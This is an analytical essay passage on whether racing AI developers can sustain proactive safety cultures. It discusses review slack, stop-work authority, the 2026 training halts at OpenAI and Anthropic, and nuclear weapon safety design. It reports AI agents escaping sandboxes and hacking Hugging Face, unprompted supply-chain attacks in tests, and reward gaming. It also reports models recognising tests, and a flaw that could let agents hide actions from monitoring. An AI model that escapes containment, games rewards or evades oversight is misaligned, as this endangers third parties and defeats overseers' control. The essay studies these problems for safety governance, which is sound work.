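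Almost any company can claim to be seeking reliability, so the weaker term, "reliability-seeking", needs a test that a company can fail. One possible test is how the company handles an anomaly that nobody can explain. A reliability-seeking organization would keep the question open, assign someone to answer it, and limit its use of the system in the meantime. NASA would have failed this test over the foam, because it kept flying for two decades without fully understanding why the foam came off. An AI laboratory could pass the test with a model only a month old.

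### How stable frontier models are

Frontier models change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 (9to5Mac, 2026, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*) and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). A carrier could not finish even the first stage of its preparation in those three weeks. Training methods have been more stable. Developers have trained large neural networks in broadly the same way for years, and their engineers have learned a lot about how training runs go wrong. But much of that knowledge is about whether the training will work, and a successful run can still produce a model that behaves in ways nobody expected.

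Models also outgrow the tests that developers use to follow these changes, so a developer can lose a reliable measure just when it badly needs one for a new model. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The best AI model at the time scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours because its present tasks are too short.

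Known causes are even scarcer. A trained model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet work out from them everything the model will be able to do, so developers test it after training to find out. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability on the company's own risk scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that the model had reached that level.

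A developer also cannot assume that a new model will fail about as often as the last one. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of it in a simulation with its hacking safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software those targets depended on, without being asked to. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

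A popular model handles more requests in a day than the Enterprise handled landings in a quarter of a century. Developers can learn quickly from this repetition about common and visible faults, such as a broken feature or a deleted file, but it helps less with rare and serious ones. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests before release and sees no dangerous behaviour. The rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 dangerous events over 100 million uses. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test. Developers also have to build up much of this evidence again for each new model.

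### A stable process around a changing model

A laboratory might reply that it can keep its process stable while the model changes. It could require a recorded review before anyone alters an important system. It could contain models while it tests them, guard them against theft, and investigate every incident in the same way. The carriers lend this reply some support, since crews went through much the same sequence of preparation each time, even though many of the sailors were new.

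Good containment can also protect people from failures that nobody has foreseen. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Air traffic control works partly on this principle. Controllers keep planes about five miles apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake whatever caused it.

The reply is convincing for hazards that depend mostly on people, computers and permissions, such as a thief copying the model, an engineer releasing the wrong version, someone connecting a test machine to the internet by mistake, or a report of trouble going unread. Other industries have decades of experience with problems like these, and a laboratory can rehearse them. It could become very good at preventing them within a few years, no matter how often it trained a new model.

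This argument is much less convincing for hazards that come from the model's own abilities. Five miles of separation is enough for two airliners because neither is trying to defeat it, but an AI agent may look for a way out of its sandbox. A sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's, and in 2026 agents got out of test environments at more than one company. Containment also ends by design when customers give an agent access to their email and files. Incident review, meanwhile, begins only after somebody notices an incident. If a model gives subtly bad advice or hides what it has done, there may be nothing to review, and if the first noticeable failure is a catastrophe, the review comes too late to prevent it.

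Premise 2 is therefore too broad. A frontier developer could plausibly earn a high-reliability record for guarding its models and controlling changes to its systems, but it could not honestly claim one for the behaviour of a model it finished training last month. It could still be reliability-seeking about that behaviour if it treated each unexplained result as a reason to go more slowly with that model until someone understood the result.

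Even the process may be less stable than it looks. Anthropic (2026) says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. If that includes code for sandboxes, tests and monitoring, each new model can change the safeguards as well as the product. A cautious developer could keep an older, more familiar model for that work, much as the carriers kept using grease pencils.

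## Slack: spare time, people and attention

A developer that keeps an older, familiar model for writing its safeguards gives up some speed. It can do this only if it has slack, or resources to spare. The proactive stage needs slack whatever the technology, and it is an open question whether a racing laboratory can have enough.

### Four kinds of slack

Money is the easiest kind of slack to recognize. A company with spare money can repeat an expensive test, build a second sandbox, or survive a quarter with a late product release. Spare time lets an engineer spend an afternoon on an odd line in a log, and leaves room in the release plan to deal with whatever she finds. Spare staff are people who know the system and whose other work can wait. When the agent in the fictional case escaped its sandbox, the proactive company was able to check every other sandbox by evening only because several people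 who understood sandboxes were free to drop what they were doing.

Paul Schulman, a political scientist who studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, described a less obvious kind of slack in *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993). He called it conceptual slack, meaning tolerated disagreement about how a system works. Departments at the plant had different theories about the same equipment and had to bargain over procedures. The bargaining took time, but it made the whole plant less likely to adopt one mistaken view.

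Suppose an agent at an AI laboratory leaves its sandbox. One team thinks it did so because the task was badly worded, while another thinks training has taught it to treat any barrier as part of the problem to solve. If managers want the teams to agree quickly, they will probably get the explanation that needs less work. Allowing the disagreement to continue may lead someone to test whether the agent still leaves the sandbox when the task is well worded.

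A company with plenty of money can still lack other kinds of slack. Money does not buy time if managers fear a rival's launch more than the expense of a delay. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that rivals can win over a company's customers, investors and best researchers during each week it holds back. A company can hire more staff, but the people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who built it, and they are busy building the next. New recruits need months of those people's attention before they are much help. Conceptual slack may be the hardest to buy, since a company can hire a thousand researchers who all learned the same methods and expect the same things of a model.

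### Why a busy reviewer is a slow one

Queueing theory shows how much difference spare staff time makes. Suppose safety reports arrive at random at a laboratory, and one reviewer handles them all in order of arrival. Review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one working day, so some reviews take an hour and others take a week. Let ρ be the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews, and W the average number of working days a report waits before its review begins.

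A new report finds L others ahead of it on average, counting the one on the reviewer's desk. Each needs a day, so W = L. Reports arrive at a rate of ρ a day, and each stays for W + 1 days, its wait plus its review, so the average number present is L = ρ(W + 1). Therefore W = ρ(W + 1), which gives

W = ρ/(1 − ρ).

The chance that the reviewer finishes a report within t days of its arrival is 1 − e^(−(1 − ρ)t). The last column of the table sets t to nine working days, about the time left before release in the fictional case.

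| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait before the review begins | Chance of a finished review within nine working days |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 days | 93% |
| 80% | 4 days | 83% |
| 90% | 9 days | 59% |
| 95% | 19 days | 36% |

The workload rises by about a third from the top row to the bottom, while the wait rises eightfold. In the bottom row, adding a second reviewer to share the queue would cut the average wait from 19 days to less than a third of a day. Each reviewer would then be idle more than half the time, which a manager looking for savings would notice immediately.

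If the launch date cannot move, the company must either launch with some reviews unfinished or speed the reviews up. Speeding them up is very tempting, because cutting the average review time by about a quarter lowers the load from 95% to 70% and the average wait from 19 days to less than two. The backlog disappears, and the dashboard doesn't show that each report gets less thought.

Real queues differ from this one. Reports tend to bunch together before a launch, which makes waits longer. Waits would be half as long if every review took the same time. A company can also review urgent reports first, but someone has to recognize which ones are urgent, and a report that an agent quietly fetched a public file may not look urgent.

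### Pressure towards the boundary

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how small savings like the shorter review add up. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three edges. Past one edge the company goes bankrupt, past another the workload becomes unbearable, and past the third there are accidents. Managers push people away from bankruptcy, people look for ways to make the work easier, and both pressures move the work towards accidents. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people vary how they do a job and keep the variations that save money or effort.

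Rasmussen also thought that layers of protection could hide the movement. Staff can let one defence lapse and see no effect, because the others still hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. This is sensible engineering, but a month without incidents cannot show that all four layers work. The company does test containment directly, by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes.

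Rasmussen drew on a set of disasters and the decisions that came before them. In one, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found that managers had pressed crews to sail early and had dismissed captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Rasmussen inferred a general drift towards the edge from several such cases, but he had no month-by-month measurement of how close any company was.

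*Archetypes for Organizational Safety* (Marais, Saleh and Leveson, 2006) models similar processes as feedback loops. In one, a safety programme works and accidents become rare, so managers conclude that the danger has passed and cut the programme. Risk then climbs for some time before an accident reveals it. These models can suggest questions for an investigator, but they don't show how often the loops occur in real companies.

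Direct observations of time pressure are narrower in scope. Gaba, Howard and Jump (1994), in *Production Pressure in the Work Environment*, surveyed anaesthetists in California, and about half said they had seen such pressure lead a colleague to do something unsafe. The survey relied on their memories and did not count injured patients. Rochlin and colleagues directly observed the risks rise on the aircraft carrier that lost two weeks of preparation.

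Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 theology students one at a time to give a talk in another building and told some of them they were late. Each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. The researchers chose at random which students to hurry, so hurry is a likely cause of the difference, although the groups were very small. Staff at an AI laboratory could ignore a line in a log much more easily than the students could ignore the man.

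There is fair evidence that hurried people notice less of other people's trouble and do less about it. The evidence that competition pushes a whole company steadily towards disaster is much weaker, because it comes from models and from companies that had already had a disaster. Together, these findings are reason to worry about racing, but they do not show that a racing company must run out of slack.

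### Testing time

The time testers get before a release is probably the most direct sign of slack at a frontier developer, but the public evidence is mainly anecdotes from one company. In 2024 an unnamed OpenAI representative acknowledged that the company had compressed its safety review of GPT-4o, according to a summary of the Washington Post's reporting that techyes reposted. A spokesperson said that the launch "didn't cut corners". *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that staff and outside groups were getting days to test new models, instead of the months they once had. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation may well do that for tests a computer can run overnight, but it helps less when a person has to think through a puzzling result.

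By November 2026 the trend seems to have changed. OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to customers, and that its new requirements slow releases. The length of the delay is hard to judge because developers do not regularly publish how many days they spend testing.

More days would not have solved every problem. 80,000 Hours says that GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not judge whether the model was safe. Another month of testing adds little if the model can recognize the tests. Somebody has to invent a better test first, and that requires slack long before the release.

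Outside assessors can supply some review time that the release schedule does not use up. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, or two person-years. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The arrangement also provides some conceptual slack, since Apollo can keep disagreeing with OpenAI. But Apollo's staff have four specific claims to assess, so they may not be free to investigate a surprise elsewhere in the company.

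### Computing power

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to a news summary of the interview (*Media Monitor*, 2026). This is a real sacrifice because the company's progress depends on computing power.

How much of the 5 to 10% of computing power is slack depends on how much the monitoring uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If that work used between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would use the entire 5 to 10%. This would make the company safer, but leave it no more spare computing power than before to investigate something unexpected.

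Monitoring also creates work for people. If it increased the number of reports by just over a third, the reviewer at 70% load would be at 95%, and reports would wait an average of 19 days. A laboratory that improves its monitoring therefore needs more people with time to review the reports.

AI laboratories rarely leave spare computing power unused. When OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August 2026, the share of its chips working on models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, other models took up about 85% of the drop, and total use barely changed. OpenAI reasonably saw this as evidence of flexibility, but it also suggests that when a safety rule frees capacity, the rest of the company uses it within days.

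An earlier promise shows why a percentage needs checking. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that the company never delivered this share and turned down the team's requests for more. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The useful measure for the team would have been how often and how quickly the company granted its requests.

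### Reassigned staff

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that they came from capability teams and that dozens of colleagues had already made the same move "for the indefinite future". Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that some are senior technical leaders.

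These are probably the most useful people a developer could move to safety work, because they know how the models were made. They may also disagree with the existing safety staff in productive ways. Moving them reduces the backlog of models to check, since fewer people produce new models and more people check them.

New work could still use up the gain. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. At an hour each, they would take 100 people four and a half weeks, though Claude may well have done some of the work. The hours people have left after clearing the backlog matter more than how many people moved.

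### Resources moved after a crisis

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The computing power that Chen described went to safety after that. According to *Media Monitor*, the New York Times reported that employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of models during training. OpenAI may have lacked the spare people and chips to act on the warning, or it may have preferred to use them elsewhere. Either way, it was reactive in Hudson's terms, because the resources came after the accident for work that staff had asked for before it.

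Anthropic's transfer is harder to classify. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it, which would make it proactive. But an executive's account of his own motives is not strong evidence, and every developer had reason to check its defences after the Hugging Face attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, though he concedes that the pressure to cut corners to compete is very real. Mathur reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay to the next model substantial when only a few months separate the leading American companies. If the gap is three months, the delay would use up about half of it, less whatever the company makes up through the smaller-scale research it has not paused.

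Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to slack in the full sense. Rojas reports that the company will keep each newly trained frontier model out of capabilities research for its first 14 days. This reserves time before anyone knows whether there is a problem. In the queueing example, a reviewer at 70% load finishes 95% of reports within ten working days (two weeks), but only 39% at 95% load. Amodei recommends that legislation require more than 60 days.

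Resources that a company moves in a crisis can become slack later if managers leave them in place after the urgent work is done. For example, a town that hires firefighters after a bad fire will have spare firefighters a year later if the council doesn't cut the budget. Anthropic's managers will be tempted to move people back from safety work when a future model falls behind schedule, because those people will know best how to speed it up.

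## Freedom to halt work

An engineer with time to look into a strange result also needs a way to stop the work that produced it. Stop-work authority is the recognized right of a person or unit to halt an activity on safety grounds without prior approval. Executives can also order a halt, but a worried engineer has to convince them first. A regulator or a court can stop work even if nobody inside the company agrees. It is unclear from the pessimistic argument which of these powers a racing laboratory lacks. The engineer's own power matters most for Hudson's top two stages, because Hudson expects initiative to come from the workforce at that point.

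The best-known example of stop-work authority is the andon cord in Toyota's car factories. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord above the assembly line, which lights a signal and brings a team leader over. If they can fix the fault before the car reaches the end of the work station, the leader cancels the signal and the line keeps moving. Otherwise that section of the line stops until someone solves the problem.

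Rochlin and colleagues found a similar right on aircraft carriers, where stopping is more disruptive. Even the most junior sailor on deck who saw a danger had a duty to suspend flight operations without asking anyone. Superiors might criticize the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong.

That protection matters because sensible stops often turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose that halting a training run for a day costs $2 million and letting a dangerous run continue costs $200 million. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2/200, or 1%. An engineer who halts runs at just above a 1% chance of danger will find no danger about 99 times in 100. If her reputation suffers after the second false alarm, she will wait until she is nearly certain of danger before halting another run.

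### Whether people use the right

Aviation provides unusually clear evidence that people often don't halt work even when the rules require it. If a plane comes in too fast, too high or badly lined up, airlines generally require the crew to abandon the landing and try again, and many promise not to blame them for it. The Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit, found that crews did so in only about 3% of these approaches. Another attempt takes some fuel and a few minutes, which is trivial compared with a day of AI training. Most of the bad approaches end safely anyway, so pilots come to think the limits are too strict, and some may be.

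In August 2012 workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leaking pipe that they could not isolate without shutting down the whole crude oil unit. Chevron had given all its employees authority to stop unsafe work, but the unit kept running for more than two hours while crews investigated the leak. The pipe then ruptured, and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 workers, who all escaped. The vapour then caught fire, and about 15,000 people living nearby sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, suggested several reasons why workers may not use such authority. They may believe that the decision belongs to someone more senior, or fear reprisals for delaying the job.

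Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig also had the right to stop work. The rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, 46% of respondents thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

Accident investigations are a biased sample because they leave out the cases where a worker stopped the job in time. The landing figures avoid this bias because they count every bad approach, and they show the same pattern. The evidence from the carriers suggests that people do use the right to halt work when their superiors visibly support it. None of this evidence comes from a software company, but there is little reason to expect AI researchers to halt work more readily than pilots do.

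### Stopping a training run

No frontier developer appears to have published a rule that lets any employee stop a training run. OpenAI has come closest. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the company's safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Those teams "are expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

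This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the opposite of what happened at NASA before Challenger. But the duty falls on particular teams and starts when a software alarm goes off. A researcher who is uneasy about a run that has set off no alarm still has to persuade somebody to stop it.

Safety staff have less formal power over larger decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its judgements at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the group, which suggests that the review is not automatic.

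Software can sometimes halt an agent more freely than staff can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that monitors Claude models during hacking tests. If a model tries to break out of the test environment, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It does this without human approval, but it can end only the task it is monitoring, and only for behaviour its designers built it to detect.

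People can also wrongly dismiss a warning. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty reinforcement learning environments (packages of tasks and scoring rules) as false alarms. As a result, models went on training in those environments for longer than they should have. The company is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

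In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training its first Claude model and decided not to release it. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei wanted more safety testing and hoped to avoid triggering a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. No accident had prompted Anthropic to hold the model back. But Amodei was trying to prevent a race, so the decision does not show what he would have done during one.

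Anthropic later made a general pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to go beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards, and hoped that competitors would make similar commitments. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety.

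Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a lone pause might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace of development and those who paused could no longer study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

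Another weakness of the new condition is that at most one company can be well ahead of all the others, and in a close race none is. If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, none would have to pause in such a race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are in a close race now.

Anthropic can still pause work even if it has not promised to. Amodei wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely, and that the company would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find out if he was wrong.

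### The halts of 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the halts at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves. They have generally not said who made the decisions, so the table names only the company.

| When | Who decided | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Did rivals stop too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | One reinforcement learning run, which went back to an earlier point | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training discarded | None known |
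| April | Anthropic | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them | About a month | None known |
| Before July | OpenAI | Internal use of a model built for very long tasks | The model got round its restrictions | Unpublished; limited access returned several weeks before 20 July | None known |
| 12 June | US government, then Anthropic | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An export-control order | Until 1 July for Fable 5 | None known |
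| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack on Hugging Face | Varied; some restarted fairly quickly | Anthropic also halted some work that summer |
| July and August | Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Claude models had entered real computer systems | Internal tests briefly, the rest several weeks or more | OpenAI, in part |
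| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Hugging Face, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Anthropic, in part |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | No; Anthropic released a model on 22 September |
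| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests | Open-ended | None known |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January | OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | None | 14 days per model | None known |

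Anthropic's halts in the spring are the least well known. In February its engineers noticed a model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and they returned to a copy saved before it learned the habit. In April the company found that it had accidentally trained some runs on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. During a month-long freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and returned them to use only after repairing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

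OpenAI's restriction on its long-task model also came before the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model had spent an hour finding a way through its sandbox to post its work on a public website. Before giving employees access again, the company replayed earlier misbehaviour to check whether its new monitors would catch it. They caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor.

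The June halt was the only one ordered by an outside body, and it went further than the order required. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the government told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Both that article and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* report that Anthropic shut off access for everyone to be sure of complying. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A government can evidently take a frontier model off the market very quickly, but this order only restricted who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic from training another.

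### Whether the halts were reactive

The two companies in the table halted work repeatedly, so the simplest reading is that racing companies can stop. Critics reply that most of the halts followed an incident, which makes them reactive in Hudson's terms.

That depends on what counts as an incident. Of the ten halts that the companies chose themselves, three followed intrusions into other people's computer systems, five followed a fault or warning sign in the company's own models or methods, and two had no reported trigger. A halt over a fault that has done no serious damage can still be proactive in Hudson's sense.

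The incident behind OpenAI's September pause closely resembles the fictional sandbox escape. A configuration error let a research model reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped much more than the affected run, as the proactive company would. But OpenAI had been through the Hugging Face attack only two months earlier, and almost any company is careful that soon after a disaster. A similar pause after a quiet year would be better evidence of its culture.

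Anthropic's April freeze is better evidence of a proactive culture, because it came before the summer's incidents. But Anthropic described it publicly only on 31 August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful all along. The company also says that by spring it was producing environments faster than ever, which strained its checking system. It let a backlog of safety work build up before stopping to clear it. A proactive company would ideally have slowed down sooner.

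No incident was reported as the cause of the pre-training delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that Amodei stressed this point. But as with Anthropic's reassigned staff, the Hugging Face attack makes it hard to tell whether the delay showed foresight or was a reaction.

### Whether rivals were slowing too

Critics also argue that OpenAI's leaders found it easy to stop because their main rival was slowing down. The dates only partly support this. On 14 August Anthropic said the safeguards described in its risk report made it unnecessary to pause work on its most capable models. Four days later OpenAI announced its pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging.

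Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training, but it did not say so until 31 August, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. Both companies were slowing down, but OpenAI's leaders could not have relied on Anthropic's pause before then unless they had heard about it privately. In September OpenAI stopped again, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later.

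The criticism fits Anthropic's November delay better, because OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and had said its new safety requirements slowed releases. Google may have been a more active rival. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and weak evidence on its own, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also says Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models, a pause that Lotz does not mention.

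### What the halts cost

None of the halts stopped all of a company's work. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during OpenAI's August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's smaller-scale research has also continued during its pre-training delay.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. At that speed, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks and still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

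A halt can also have commercial benefits. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. The delay may not explain the rise, because his essay covered many other subjects, but investors did not punish the company for it. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion when it went public earlier that month, so it could afford to wait.

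The evidence therefore contradicts premise 3 if "freedom to halt work" means that executives can stop important work for a few weeks. It does not show that they could stop for six months while a rival took a clear lead, because neither company has tried. The premise also looks stronger if ordinary staff must have this freedom, because they have no published right to stop a training run at either company.

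### Deciding when to restart

A company that can halt work also has to be able to keep it halted. OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, which the company announced on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During the pause, teams of its agents tried to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses that allowed this before it resumed.

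OpenAI apparently judged for itself that the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported several vulnerabilities from an earlier review of the company's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither had verified the repairs.

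After the August pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Anthropic did something similar in the spring, when it gave each team it had moved to security work strict criteria to meet before returning to its usual job. Most teams had met them by early summer.

Anthropic's pre-training delay was still in force in early December, and the company is next due to decide in January whether to restart. It says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, but it does not appear to have published a standard that outsiders could use to check that judgement. If a rival releases a clearly better model before January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its safeguards are ready just when waiting would most hurt its competitive position.

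## Nuclear weapons laboratories as a counter-example

An AI company that waits for better safeguards may lose ground to a rival, and the people who designed American nuclear weapons had a similar worry for much of the Cold War. Their weapons have been through plane crashes, fires and a missile explosion, yet none has produced an accidental nuclear detonation. If laboratories in an arms race could prevent that, perhaps racing does not rule out a proactive or generative safety culture, the top two levels of Hudson's ladder.

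Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of American weapons. Sandia designs most of the rest, including the electrical system that arms and fires them. People who cite these laboratories as a model are usually thinking of the safety of the weapons. The laboratories' record of protecting their own workers and neighbours is much worse and needs separate treatment.

### Designing for accidents

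In a typical nuclear weapon, high explosive surrounds a plutonium core called a pit. The explosive has to detonate at several points almost simultaneously to squeeze the pit evenly. A crash is more likely to set it off at one point, which squeezes the pit unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation has less than one chance in a million of causing a nuclear explosion. Engineers normally counted any nuclear energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT as a nuclear explosion, according to the Sandia report *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments*.

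One-point safety does not protect against stray current that reaches the electrical system and fires the explosive at all the right points. Crews could once rule out an accidental nuclear explosion by keeping the nuclear material apart from the weapon until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began to seal the pit inside, partly so that weapons would be ready sooner. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that many weapons relied on a switch armed by a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, which could also come from a loose wire in a crash or a bored crew member playing with the control.

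In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set two more limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation before anyone sends a weapon its arming signal:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and use
- one in a million for each accident the weapon is in

Experience could not confirm numbers like these. If sealed weapons had been through 30 serious accidents without a nuclear detonation, the arithmetic used for the space shuttle would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about one in ten per accident. Walske's limit was 100,000 times stricter. Sandia's new safety group concluded that there had been too few accidents for a meaningful calculation.

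The group therefore burned and crushed weapon parts to see what would happen. The results alarmed even the safety engineers. Circuit boards that were supposed to block electricity could char and conduct it, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch.

By 1972 Sandia had a design that did not depend on predicting how damaged parts would behave. Metal barriers enclose the parts needed for detonation and keep out stray electricity. The arming signal still has to get through, so the designers added a mechanical switch called a strong link. It lets electricity through only after receiving a particular complex pattern, which an electrical fault is extremely unlikely to imitate. The pattern is not stored in the weapon, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently in its safe position.

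A hot enough fire would eventually destroy the barriers and the strong link. The designers therefore gave the weapon a weak link, a part it needs to detonate, built to fail at a much lower temperature. The weapon stops working before a fire opens a path to the detonators.

Nobody can run enough tests to prove that one switch fails only once in a million accidents, so designers combine several safeguards. Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand accidents will fail together once in a million if their failures are unrelated. But if one failure in a hundred also disables the other safeguard, perhaps because the same fire reaches both, they will fail together roughly once in 100,000 accidents, which is ten times too often.

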